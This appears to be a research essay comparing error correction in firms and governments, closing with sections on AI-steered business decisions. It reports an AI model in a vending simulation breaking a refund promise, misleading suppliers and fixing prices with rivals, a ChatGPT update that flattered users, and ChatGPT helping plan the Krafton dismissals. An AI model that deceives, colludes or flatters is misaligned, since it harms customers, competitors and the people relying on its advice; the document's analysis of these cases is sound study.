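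This concession matters because a voter loses almost nothing by voting badly. Suppose the wrong government would cost her $1,000 and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election. Her expected loss from a bad vote is a hundredth of a cent, while choosing the wrong car could cost her the full $1,000. But a shareholder with a hundred shares in a large company also has little reason to study how to vote. The objection is therefore a reason to trust customers' judgment more than voters', but not to trust small shareholders' judgment more than voters'.

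Caplan later wrote in *Wittman Versus the Last 25 Years of American Democracy* that events this century had made it hard for almost everyone to stay so optimistic about democracy. Bad policies count against Wittman's claim that democracy is efficient, but they don't show that markets would have corrected similar mistakes sooner.

### One government at a time

Gordon Tullock compared elections to an auction in a 1965 paper. A town that needs only one electricity network can let companies bid for the right to run it for several years. The winner then has no rival until the next auction. Wohlgemuth (1999), in *Entry Barriers in Politics*, developed the comparison and found that elections control the winner less tightly than such an auction would. Electricity companies can bid on price, but parties offer vague promises on dozens of subjects, and the winning party has no legal duty to keep them.

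New competitors also face barriers. Some are legal, such as the years between elections or Germany's rule that a party generally needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament. Others are unintended, because voters have seen the incumbent govern and can only guess how a newcomer would do. Incumbents also create barriers on purpose, for example by changing election rules or giving agencies such detailed instructions that a later government will struggle to redirect them.

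Tullock and Becker disagreed less than this contrast suggests. Mulligan and Tsui group them together because both saw elections as competition for a temporary monopoly. The dispute is mostly about how high the barriers are, and markets have barriers too. Cowen and colleagues point out that large firms often have only one or two serious rivals, as Apple's phones and Google's Android do, but still respond to customers.

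Even if barriers are low, voters can't test alternatives the way buyers can. A car buyer can try two cars, while a voter has to compare a government's record with a rival's promises. Market selection works on practices that exist side by side, but a country has only one national tax policy at a time, so voters can't watch a better one gain ground at home.

The barriers have some benefits. Wohlgemuth quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who compared a politician who must constantly fight for office to a rider so busy staying in the saddle that he can't plan his ride. A government that voters could dismiss every month would rarely start a reform that hurts for two years before it helps. Longer terms delay the correction of real mistakes, but they may also prevent some false corrections, just as less frequent company reports might.

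How often incumbents lose is a poor measure of the pressure on them, as Ferejohn's model implied. Stigler showed that two parties could split the vote evenly either because they were competing hard for the same voters or because they had agreed not to compete. Mulligan and Tsui add that a leader with no challengers may govern well because governing badly would attract them.

CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* offers a more direct measure. In its model, a self-interested government collects taxes *T*, spends *C* on public services and keeps the rest. Higher taxes shorten its expected time in office, *D*. If it maximises its total takings, (*T* − *C*) × *D*, it will choose taxes so that

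(*T* − *C*) / *T* = 1/*ε*,

where *ε* is the percentage by which its time in office shrinks when taxes rise by 1 percent. The government keeps half of all taxes if *ε* is 2, but only a fifth if *ε* is 5. A monopolist's profit margin follows the same rule, with lost sales in place of lost time in office. What restrains a leader in this model is how much her conduct changes her chance of staying, and an average removal rate can't show that.

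### Different tests of success

Markets and elections may also reward different qualities. Wagner and Yazigi (2014), in *Form vs. substance in selection through competition*, compare the two to diving and swimming, since a champion diver need not be a champion swimmer. The working paper *Competition and Selection in Political Economy* concludes that the two probably select for notably different qualities.

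Markets and elections may each miss errors that the other catches. A factory that saves money by polluting a river can keep its customers, who may live far away, but people downstream can vote against a government that allows the pollution. Voters may never notice that a ministry pays too much for paper, whereas a company that overpays for its supplies earns less than its rivals.

### Companies and agencies

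In a 1976 book, Herbert Kaufman asked whether government agencies are immortal. He compared lists of American federal agencies from 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of the 421 agencies on them had ended.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) explains why this figure is too low. An agency that Congress created in 1930 and closed in 1960 appears on neither list. If Congress had created 100 agencies in 1930 and 4 percent of those remaining had closed each year, only 17 would have been left by 1973. Kaufman's method would have counted those 17 and no closures. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

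Lewis instead collected every agency in the government's official manual that began between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory bodies and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997, which is 59 percent, although the paper prints 62. His statistical models cover 423 of the agencies over 6,477 agency-years, so the annual removal rate was

251 / 6,477 ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 percent. At that rate, half of a group of agencies would be gone in about 17 and a half years.

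Madeleine Daepp and her co-authors studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They reported in 2015 that the half-life of a listed company was about ten years, whatever its industry or age. The annual rate is therefore

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percent, about 1.7 times the rate for agencies.

Much of that difference may come from counting mergers as endings, even though a company that merges may go on making the same products in the same factories. Geoffrey West, one of Daepp's co-authors, wrote in his 2017 book *Scale* that about 45 percent of the listed companies that disappeared had merged or been bought, and that only about 9 percent had gone bankrupt or closed. Applied to the 6.7 percent, those shares give about 3 percent a year for mergers and 0.6 percent for failures.

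Agencies often survive in a similar way. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. Lewis notes that the government rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on. Many agency closures are therefore more like mergers than bankruptcies, and his figures don't show how often the work stopped.

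An agency is only part of a government, so its closest equivalent in a company is a division. When Congress closes an agency, the agency is corrected from outside, but the government is correcting itself.

An agency's closure also does not show that it had done anything wrong. Lewis found that the risk of closure rose by about 67 percent when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at that time and the other party controlled both later. Republicans abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, soon after they won Congress. They said they were saving money, but many resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care. Whether this was a correction or a false correction depends largely on the observer's politics.

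Some closures do follow clear failures. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, cite the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after a crisis among the savings banks it supervised. They argue that politicians learn about agencies slowly because agencies seldom make the news, and usually only when something has gone badly wrong. Politicians also hesitate to close an agency because they can't easily recreate it. Consistent with this, the risk of closure peaked about five years after an agency began, rather than at the start.

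Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the budget deficit was high. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing staff and move the work elsewhere. So a shortage of cash, which can force a company into bankruptcy, seems to delay an agency's closure.

### Chief executives and governments

If incumbents lose a share *s* of elections held every four years, the equivalent annual removal rate is

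1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/4).

The party holding the White House lost 11 of the 20 American presidential elections from 1948 to 2024, or 55 percent, which is equivalent to an annual rate of 18 percent. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that 4.4 to 6.4 percent of chief executives of listed American companies lose their jobs each year because of poor results.

These figures aren't quite comparable, because a party can lose the presidency for reasons unrelated to its results. Counting departures for any reason makes the comparison fairer. The presidency changed hands 14 times in the 76 years to January 2025, or about 18 percent a year, compared with 11.7 percent a year for chief executives.

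The presidency is only one office, and a party that dominates its country's politics may go decades without losing. Using the higher estimate for chief executives, solving the formula for *s* shows that a government is removed less often than the average chief executive is for poor results only if it loses fewer than about 23 percent of elections. Members of the US House lost less often than that in 2024, when voters removed them at a rate of about 2 percent a year.

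Elections are slow because nothing happens until a fixed date, but many governments lose when the date comes. A mistake made at a random point in a four-year term comes two years before the next election on average. If the government survives that vote, the mistake waits four more years for another chance. The average time until the government loses office is therefore

2 + 4 × (1 − *s*)/*s* years,

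which is 5.3 years when *s* is 55 percent. At a steady 6.4 percent a year, the average wait for a chief executive to lose her job over poor results would be about 15 years, or about seven for one whose results stayed at the 5th percentile. A bad government may also lose more often than the average one. So for leaders the evidence runs against the skeptical claim, at least where the governing party loses as often as it does in American presidential elections.

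A change of leader may achieve more in a firm than in a government, because a new chief executive can usually sell a failing division without rivals' approval, while a new president may need votes in Congress to repeal a law.

### Acquisitions and laws

Buying another company is one of the largest decisions a firm makes, and researchers can see when the firm gives up on it. In a 1992 paper, Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach studied 271 large acquisitions completed between 1971 and 1982. By the end of 1989, the buyers had sold or otherwise disposed of almost 44 percent of the businesses, after about seven years on average. Of the disposals they could classify, Kaplan and Weisbach judged 34 to 50 percent to be failures. If the unclassified disposals failed at the same rate, 15 to 22 percent of all the acquisitions ended as recognised failures.

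Investors had reacted worse, on average, to the announcements of the deals that later failed. The stock market gave some warning within days, but the buyers kept these businesses for years. Some of that delay may have been reasonable, since a buyer needs time to learn whether it can fix a weak business.

The acquisitions were about twelve and a half years old on average at the end of 1989. A removal rate of 4.5 percent a year would leave 56 percent of them in place after that long. In Freitas-Groff's study of American referendums, nearly 80 percent of the state policies that narrowly passed were still in place a century later, which implies an average removal rate of 0.2 percent a year. On these figures, firms gave up acquisitions about twenty times as fast as states dropped policies.

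This is some of the best evidence for the skeptical claim, but the two rates are only loosely comparable. Both include sound decisions, and a good law should last longer than a good acquisition, which the owner may sell at a profit. A policy that voters approved directly may also be harder to repeal than an ordinary regulation.

A new federal agency may be a better match for an acquisition than a state law is. Agencies and acquisitions are both new units that a large organisation can later close, break up or hand to somebody else. Agencies ended at a rate of 3.9 percent a year and acquisitions at 4.5 percent, so firms' advantage nearly disappears in this comparison. Agencies have annual budgets and political opponents who remember them, while many laws drop out of public debate.

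### What researchers have measured

| What can be removed | Removal rate (percent a year) | Delay from error to correction | Reach | False corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of listed US companies | 4.4 to 6.4 for poor results | Unmeasured; boards mainly judge the last three to four years | Unmeasured | Disputed; dismissals may rise in industry slumps |
| The party holding the US presidency | 18 | Unmeasured; the next election is two years away on average | Unmeasured | Unmeasured; voters may punish bad luck |
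| Listed North American companies | 6.7, including about 0.6 for failures | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Disputed; courts may close some firms worth saving |
| US federal agencies | 3.9 | Unmeasured; closures peak about five years after creation | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Large acquisitions | 4.5 | About seven years for those given up | Unmeasured; 15 to 22 percent of all deals ended as recognised failures | Unmeasured |
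| State policies that narrowly passed | 0.2 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

Nobody has measured reach in any of the six cases, because that would require a list of errors that includes the uncorrected ones. Kaplan and Weisbach came closest, but they judged success only for acquisitions that the buyers later gave up. Some of those the buyers kept probably failed too. A better study would draw a random sample of decisions, judge each by a standard fixed in advance, and follow them all for twenty years.

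The removal rates can't fill this gap because they include good leaders and decisions as well as bad ones, and they exclude zombie firms for as long as lenders keep them open.

### When governments correct firms

Governments provide some of the correction that firms receive. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that fully controlled emissions only during official tests. Customers had little reason to leave, because the cars drove well and used little fuel. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company of breaking the law, and Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned five days later.

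The correction took about seven years from the first sales. A regulator forced it, although a count of chief executives who lost their jobs would include this departure. Bankruptcy judges and securities regulators also help produce the corrections that people credit to markets.

Errors in government can prolong errors in firms. During the 1980s the Federal Home Loan Bank Board let many savings banks stay open after their losses had used up their capital, and some of them made riskier loans in the hope of recovering. Congress had to correct the regulator before many of the banks could be closed. A country with slow, badly run courts and regulators would probably correct its companies more slowly too, so the difference in correction speed can't be a fixed property of firms and governments. Private investors can also put pressure on a government by selling its bonds.

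### Most firms are not listed

The figures for chief executives and companies cover only listed firms, which are a tiny minority. The SEC estimates that 1,195 companies are about a fifth of those its reporting proposal would affect, which implies a total of about 6,000. The United States has more than six million employers, so only about one in a thousand files quarterly reports.

An unlisted firm has no share price that would fall after a mistake, and a hostile bidder can't buy its shares on an exchange. Often the owner also runs it, so no board can dismiss her. She still depends on customers and perhaps on a bank, and in a new firm they can be enough to correct her. According to government statistics, about half of new American businesses close within five years, or about 13 percent a year. Some close because the owner retires or finds a better job, so the failure rate is lower.

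That is about twice the rate at which listed companies disappear, and it fits the example of a restaurant that serves bad food and soon closes. But the rate falls as firms get older, and an established family business without debt may face less outside pressure than a listed company or an elected government. The skeptical claim therefore fits young, small firms best. A mistake at one of these firms usually harms far fewer people than a mistake by a national government or a large company.

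## Where the comparison fails for AI-steered decisions

The removal rates for leaders, agencies and acquisitions come from years when people made the decisions, mostly with human advisers. AI advisers could lead many firms into the same mistake at once and make its cause harder for outsiders to find. How much this matters today depends on how far executives and boards let AI systems shape their decisions.

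### How boards use AI in 2026

OnBoard (2026), which sells software to boards, surveyed 531 governance professionals and found that 92 percent of the directors among them used AI for some of their board work, up from 69 percent in its 2025 survey. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 49 percent of respondents at mid-sized companies had started to bring AI into boardroom decisions. The figure comes from just over 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the United States, Scandinavia and the Middle East.

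These numbers are probably too high, because people who like AI are more willing to answer questions about it. The Norwegian business school NHH warns of this bias in its own survey, in which 57 percent of the 777 respondents used AI every day.

Boards that use AI also rarely let it make decisions. Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*, found that boards mostly used it to summarise reports and prepare for meetings. BriefGlance's *Boardroom Scenario Planning Overwhelmed as AI Adoption Lags* reports a survey of 200 directors of American public companies in which only 10 percent used AI tools for scenario planning.

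AI-steered decisions still seem uncommon in boardrooms, judging by the surveys, but these would miss a chief executive who uses a chatbot to settle a question the night before a meeting. The evidence so far on how such decisions go wrong comes from experiments and a few cases.

### A hundred firms with one adviser

If 100 firms of equal size face the same decision, and each has its own adviser with an independent one-in-ten chance of getting it wrong, about ten firms will make the mistake. The chance that none will is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The firms that err then fall behind the rest, and a customer who leaves one of them will probably find a better firm.

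If all 100 firms use the same adviser, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them errs and a 10 percent chance that they all do. The average number of firms that err is still ten, so sharing an adviser doesn't produce more mistakes. But when the adviser is wrong, no firm gains on its rivals, because market selection works only on differences between firms.

A mistake that all firms share may not reduce their profits. If every firm follows advice that makes it overpay for supplies by $1 a unit, each can raise its price by about $1 without losing customers to the others. Customers then bear most of the cost, and no firm's accounts look worse than its rivals'.

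Real markets have several advisers whose mistakes partly overlap. Let *w*ⱼ be the share of firms that use adviser *j*, and let *c* be the correlation between the errors of any two advisers. With equal-sized firms, the average strength of selection, as a share of its greatest possible value, is

(1 − Σ *w*ⱼ²) × (1 − *c*).

The first factor is the chance that two firms picked at random use different advisers. The second adjusts for the possibility that different advisers make the same mistake.

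| Number of equally popular advisers | Strength if they err independently | Strength if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent | 45 percent |

The skeptic can point out that AI companies compete with one another, and the table shows a few would be enough. With three independent advisers, selection keeps two-thirds of its strength, and all three would be wrong together only one time in a thousand.

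A firm that ignores the common advice can also profit from everyone else's mistake, but a better practice that starts with a tiny share of the market can take decades to spread unless other firms copy it. The skeptic's case therefore depends mostly on the advisers being independent.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and harder questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

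Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike* (Shashwat Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure accounts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right.

Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so these percentages measure how similar shared failures are, not how often they occur. They are therefore not the correlation *c* in the formula. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because many test questions include a tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, which partly offsets the similarity.

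Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these people were presumably unsuitable, and careful recruiters would also have rejected them. But a good applicant whom one model underrated would have had a poor chance at the other firms too.

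In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked leading models to weigh seven pairs of opposed business strategies, such as selling a distinctive product or competing on cost. In thousands of simulations, the models almost always preferred the same fashionable options, whatever the company's situation, according to a summary by NYU Stern, Levina's business school. According to the article, published in Harvard Business Review, the models differed much from one another only on whether to explore new business or exploit the existing one.

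Fortune (2026) suggested that this may be an old problem, and human consultants also follow fashions. An executive who supplies her own figures and argues with the model may also get better advice than a simulated company does. And if nearly every firm in an industry tries to be distinctive, the few that compete on cost may do very well, and their success would then correct the shared mistake.

### An experiment with executives

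An experiment on share-price forecasts shows how a chatbot can push many managers in the same direction. For *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) recruited about 300 managers and executives. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each participant looked at a recent chart of AI chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while the rest consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to one another. Everyone then forecast the price again.

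Participants who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, it turned out that talking to colleagues had made forecasts more accurate and using ChatGPT had made them less accurate. ChatGPT users had also become more likely to forecast a price to the cent, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

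In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason. They found that language models overestimate how much recent share-price trends will continue and give ranges for future returns that are too narrow. Nvidia's shares had risen steeply before the experiment.

The result on accuracy is weak evidence, because every forecast was about Nvidia's share price over one month. If the price had jumped, the same optimism would have looked like skill. The version of ChatGPT used also had no live market data, and current models are much more capable. The shift in opinion is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the price did next. A single adviser, ChatGPT, made a large group more optimistic on average, while conversation among people with different views made them less optimistic.

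### The firm closes and the adviser stays

In Nelson and Winter's theory, a bad routine disappears when the firm that follows it closes. A bad routine in an AI adviser can outlast the firms that follow it, because the adviser belongs to the company that sells it. Suppose that 40 of 100 firms use an adviser with a slight flaw, and that five of the 40 fail because of it. The adviser then has 35 of the remaining 95 firms, or 37 percent. If its seller signs up five surviving firms that don't already use it, its share rises to 42 percent, compared with 40 percent before the failures.

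Human advisers can also survive a client's failure, but it sometimes ruins them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001. After a criminal conviction and the loss of most of its clients, Andersen stopped auditing listed American companies by the end of August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's role at Enron was public because auditors sign the accounts they check, which AI advisers don't do.

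The skeptic's best answer is that a firm can change its model in a day, so nobody needs to remove the adviser. The seller can also correct the model for every customer at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, whereas Coca-Cola took 79 days to reverse New Coke.

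This would be faster outside correction than markets or elections have usually managed. But it worked because the fault was obvious to anyone who used the product. If a model slightly overrated acquisitions, its users might need years of results from many firms to notice. An update can also introduce a new fault for every customer on the same day.

In Project Vend, Anthropic worked with the AI company Andon Labs to test how well a model could manage a business. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in a chat channel. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

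When an employee questioned a staff discount that applied to nearly all customers, the system announced it would end the discount, then brought it back within days. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used newer models and made the system check costs before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. At about the same time, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked a similar system in their newsroom into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

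These tests partly support the skeptic, since losses appeared within weeks and a better model helped. However, the correction came from engineers studying the shop. Customers had no reason to complain about prices below cost.

### When harmful advice is profitable

Market selection removes practices that lose money, so it can't remove advice that enriches a firm at other people's expense. Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending machine business, instructing them to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance after a year. It reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model. The model had also promised a customer a refund and not paid it, misled suppliers, and persuaded competing machines to fix prices. A real shop that behaved this way might gain market share until somebody caught it.

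Something similar has happened with older pricing software. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords. The department said the recommendations used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them avoid undercutting one another. Landlords had little reason to drop advice that raised their income, and a tenant who moved might find that the next building used the same software to set rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing and agreed to a settlement in November 2025, about three years after the news organisation ProPublica drew attention to the software.

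The skeptic can answer that courts make firms pay for such harm. Let *B* be what the firm gains from the advice, *H* the harm to others, and *q* the chance that the firm has to pay for the harm. Liability deters the firm if

*q* × *H* > *B*.

If an AI's advice earns a firm $5 million and costs others $20 million, the firm will follow it unless it thinks the chance of having to pay the $20 million is more than one in four. That chance is lower when each victim loses only a little or doesn't know who caused the loss.

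Insurers could add pressure by charging more for risky uses of AI, as they do for dangerous drivers. But such insurance is difficult to provide when many firms rely on the same AI model. Insurers need claims to be mostly unrelated, so that premiums from the many customers who have no accident pay for the few who do. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Some in the industry worried that a single faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once.

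Elections have a similar flaw, since they reward advice that wins votes. If a minister asked an AI system for popular policies, it might well recommend flood relief payments over flood defences, because American voters have rewarded relief but not defences. Neither markets nor elections catch advice that succeeds by harming people who can't respond, such as future customers or future voters.

### Decisions faster than their correction

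The harm from a flawed adviser depends on how many decisions it makes before someone stops it. Suppose a manager reviews the prices of 200 products once a month and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If it takes three months for anyone to notice and change the method, the manager will have set six bad prices. An AI system that reviews every price daily with the same error rate will have set about 180 in that time. To limit the system to six bad prices, someone would have to correct it within about three days.

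If outside pressure corrects a firm four times as fast as a government, but the firm's AI system makes five times as many decisions as the government, more errors build up at the firm. Firms may well hand decisions to AI sooner than governments do, because fewer people have to agree.

Automation can multiply a government's errors too. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised the number of benefit reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, so each month of delay in stopping it did far more harm than under the old system.

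In an extreme case, correction can come too late even if it takes less than an hour. On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. After the loss, the market corrected the company about as fast as a market can. Investors had to rescue Knight within a week, and a rival agreed to buy it that December.

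The skeptic can reply that fast decisions also produce evidence fast. A retailer will notice 180 bad prices sooner than six, and it can try the system in three shops before using it in three hundred. This is a good answer for small decisions that a firm repeats and can undo, but a much weaker one for decisions it makes once, such as selling a division or dismissing its leaders.

### The Krafton case

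In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that makes *Subnautica*, for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's later revenue was high enough. The contract left control of the studio with its two founders and its manager, Ted Gill, for as long as any of them worked there, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct.

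By May 2025 Krafton expected a successful sequel to trigger a payment of about $192 million. Judge Lori Will (2026) writes in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that on June 2 a colleague warned Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be hard to cancel.

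Kim kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force. He later got a strategy in case the studio's leaders refused a deal, which included taking control of the account the studio used to publish its games. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month.

| Date | Days since Kim consulted ChatGPT | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | 29 | Krafton dismisses Gill and the founders |
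| July 10, 2025 | 38 | The studio's former owners sue |
| November 17, 2025 | 168 | The trial begins in Delaware |
| March 16, 2026 | 287 | The court rules against Krafton and reinstates Gill |
| March 24, 2026 | 295 | Krafton's shareholders reappoint Kim |
| July 1, 2026 | 394 | News of a settlement, under which Gill leaves again |

A state court corrected the dismissal after 258 days by enforcing an unusually protective contract, after the judge had agreed to hear part of the case early. That is much shorter than the four years between national elections, which seems to support the skeptical claim, but an employee without such a contract would have had little hope of a reversal.

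The usual corporate mechanisms did much less. Eight days after the ruling, shareholders reappointed Kim although the share price was less than half its initial public offering price, as Lee reported for the Korean outlet Digital Today. One shareholder raised the lawsuit as a risk. Kim was still chief executive in November 2026, when he presented the company's third-quarter results (정, 2026, *크래프톤, 영업이익 35.5% 줄었는데 게임스컴 신작 5종 내년 전부 출시 예고*).

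The court gave the studio an extra 258 days to earn the payment, but it could not undo the missed August 2025 release or the departure of important staff. Under the settlement, the studio's employees get larger bonuses than the contract required (Parreno, 2026, *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*). Gill gave up his bonus and his job. The sequel had sold 4 million copies by then, so the delay did not ruin it.

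Avoiding the payment was Kim's idea, and both his colleague and ChatGPT told him at first that it would be difficult. But ChatGPT supplied much of the plan, so the decision was at least partly AI-steered. A human adviser might also have helped him, but a lawyer who could lose her licence or reputation would have had stronger reasons to refuse.

### What outsiders can find out

Most bad decisions never lead to a trial, and the public knows about Kim's conversations with ChatGPT only because the studio's former owners sued. He admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant chats, and the court relied partly on messages in which he told colleagues about ChatGPT's answers.

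Many companies themselves don't know how much AI shapes their decisions. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance, many of whom help run board meetings, and found that respondents were mostly unsure whether their directors used AI for board work. OnBoard found that 63 percent of boards had no formal policy on AI use.

If nobody knows that an AI system caused a mistake, replacing the leader may leave the system in use. A board that dismisses its chief executive after three poor years may hire a successor who asks the same model the same questions. The dismissal would count as performance-induced turnover, but the company's decisions might not improve. Voters who replace a finance minister face the same problem.

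Alchian argued that the market can eliminate a failing firm without anyone knowing why it failed. But the firm's rivals can learn from the failure only if they know its cause, and selection doesn't correct an AI adviser whose other customers are still in business.

Lawsuits may bring more of these cases to light. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a law firm's analysis of the Krafton ruling, warns that an executive's questions to a chatbot may not be confidential the way talks with a lawyer are, and that the other side may be able to use them as evidence. A chatbot can also leave a fuller record than an informal conversation. But executives who read such warnings may be more careful about what they write and keep.

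Governments' use of AI may be easier to inspect than firms'. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used a freedom of information law to obtain the questions that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on. Officials refuse many requests, but no such law lets a customer or a journalist see what a private company's chief executive asked.

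### If governments use the same models

None of this is a reason to worry less about AI in government, because governments often use the same advisers as firms. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1. The skeptic has a strong point that even a hundred firms sharing one adviser can switch to different ones and compare the results through competition, which a country with a single tax policy can't do.

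Shared models create a further problem when a government checks a firm. Kim and colleagues found that a language model grading other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A bank regulator that used AI to review a bank's AI-written risk plan could miss errors in the same way, and the bank would lose one of its outside correctors.

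The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they can use it fully. They think people will stay in control of important decisions, partly because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes to be good business. Existing institutions would then have time to adapt.

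The history of self-driving cars fits this view fairly well. Uber gave up its self-driving programme in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. However, California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits within about three weeks of the accident, so the quickest correction came from the government. The accident was also public and easy to blame on the car, unlike the harm from a poor strategy.

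### Do markets and elections depend on people?

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors raise a deeper objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of this work, people could keep the right to shop and vote but have much less influence over companies and governments when they do.

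The argument about companies is that losing customers hurts less when those customers account for a smaller share of sales. If households provide 90 percent of a company's sales and a tenth of them leave, the company loses 9 percent of its revenue. If it sells mainly to AI-run businesses and households provide only 20 percent, it loses 2 percent. The company might not notice, and a lender or bidder would have little reason to act.

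More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from personal income taxes and payroll taxes, so a government that ruins its citizens' livelihoods also ruins its own finances. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing a few AI companies would have more reason to please those companies and would depend less on its citizens' cooperation. It could still lose an election, but the companies could spend heavily to influence the vote.

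Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent, since many of their rulers can pay for the state without taxing citizens much and face little pressure from them. But Norway, which also earns a great deal from oil, has remained a well-run democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. Retired people do little paid work in most rich countries, yet governments treat them well because they vote.

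These examples show that people can keep political power without being economically necessary, at least while others who share their interests are still needed. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a world where hardly anyone would be needed, which no country has experienced. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor largely about whether organisations will hand over important decisions to AI, and how quickly. The board surveys partly support both sides, since directors took up AI very quickly but still use it mainly to prepare for meetings.

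If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, customers and voters would lose power together, and past removal rates would be a poor guide to how quickly either group could correct an AI-steered decision. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think a government's AI adviser is safer than a company's. But it does weaken the skeptic's reassurance about companies, which depends on firms needing their customers.
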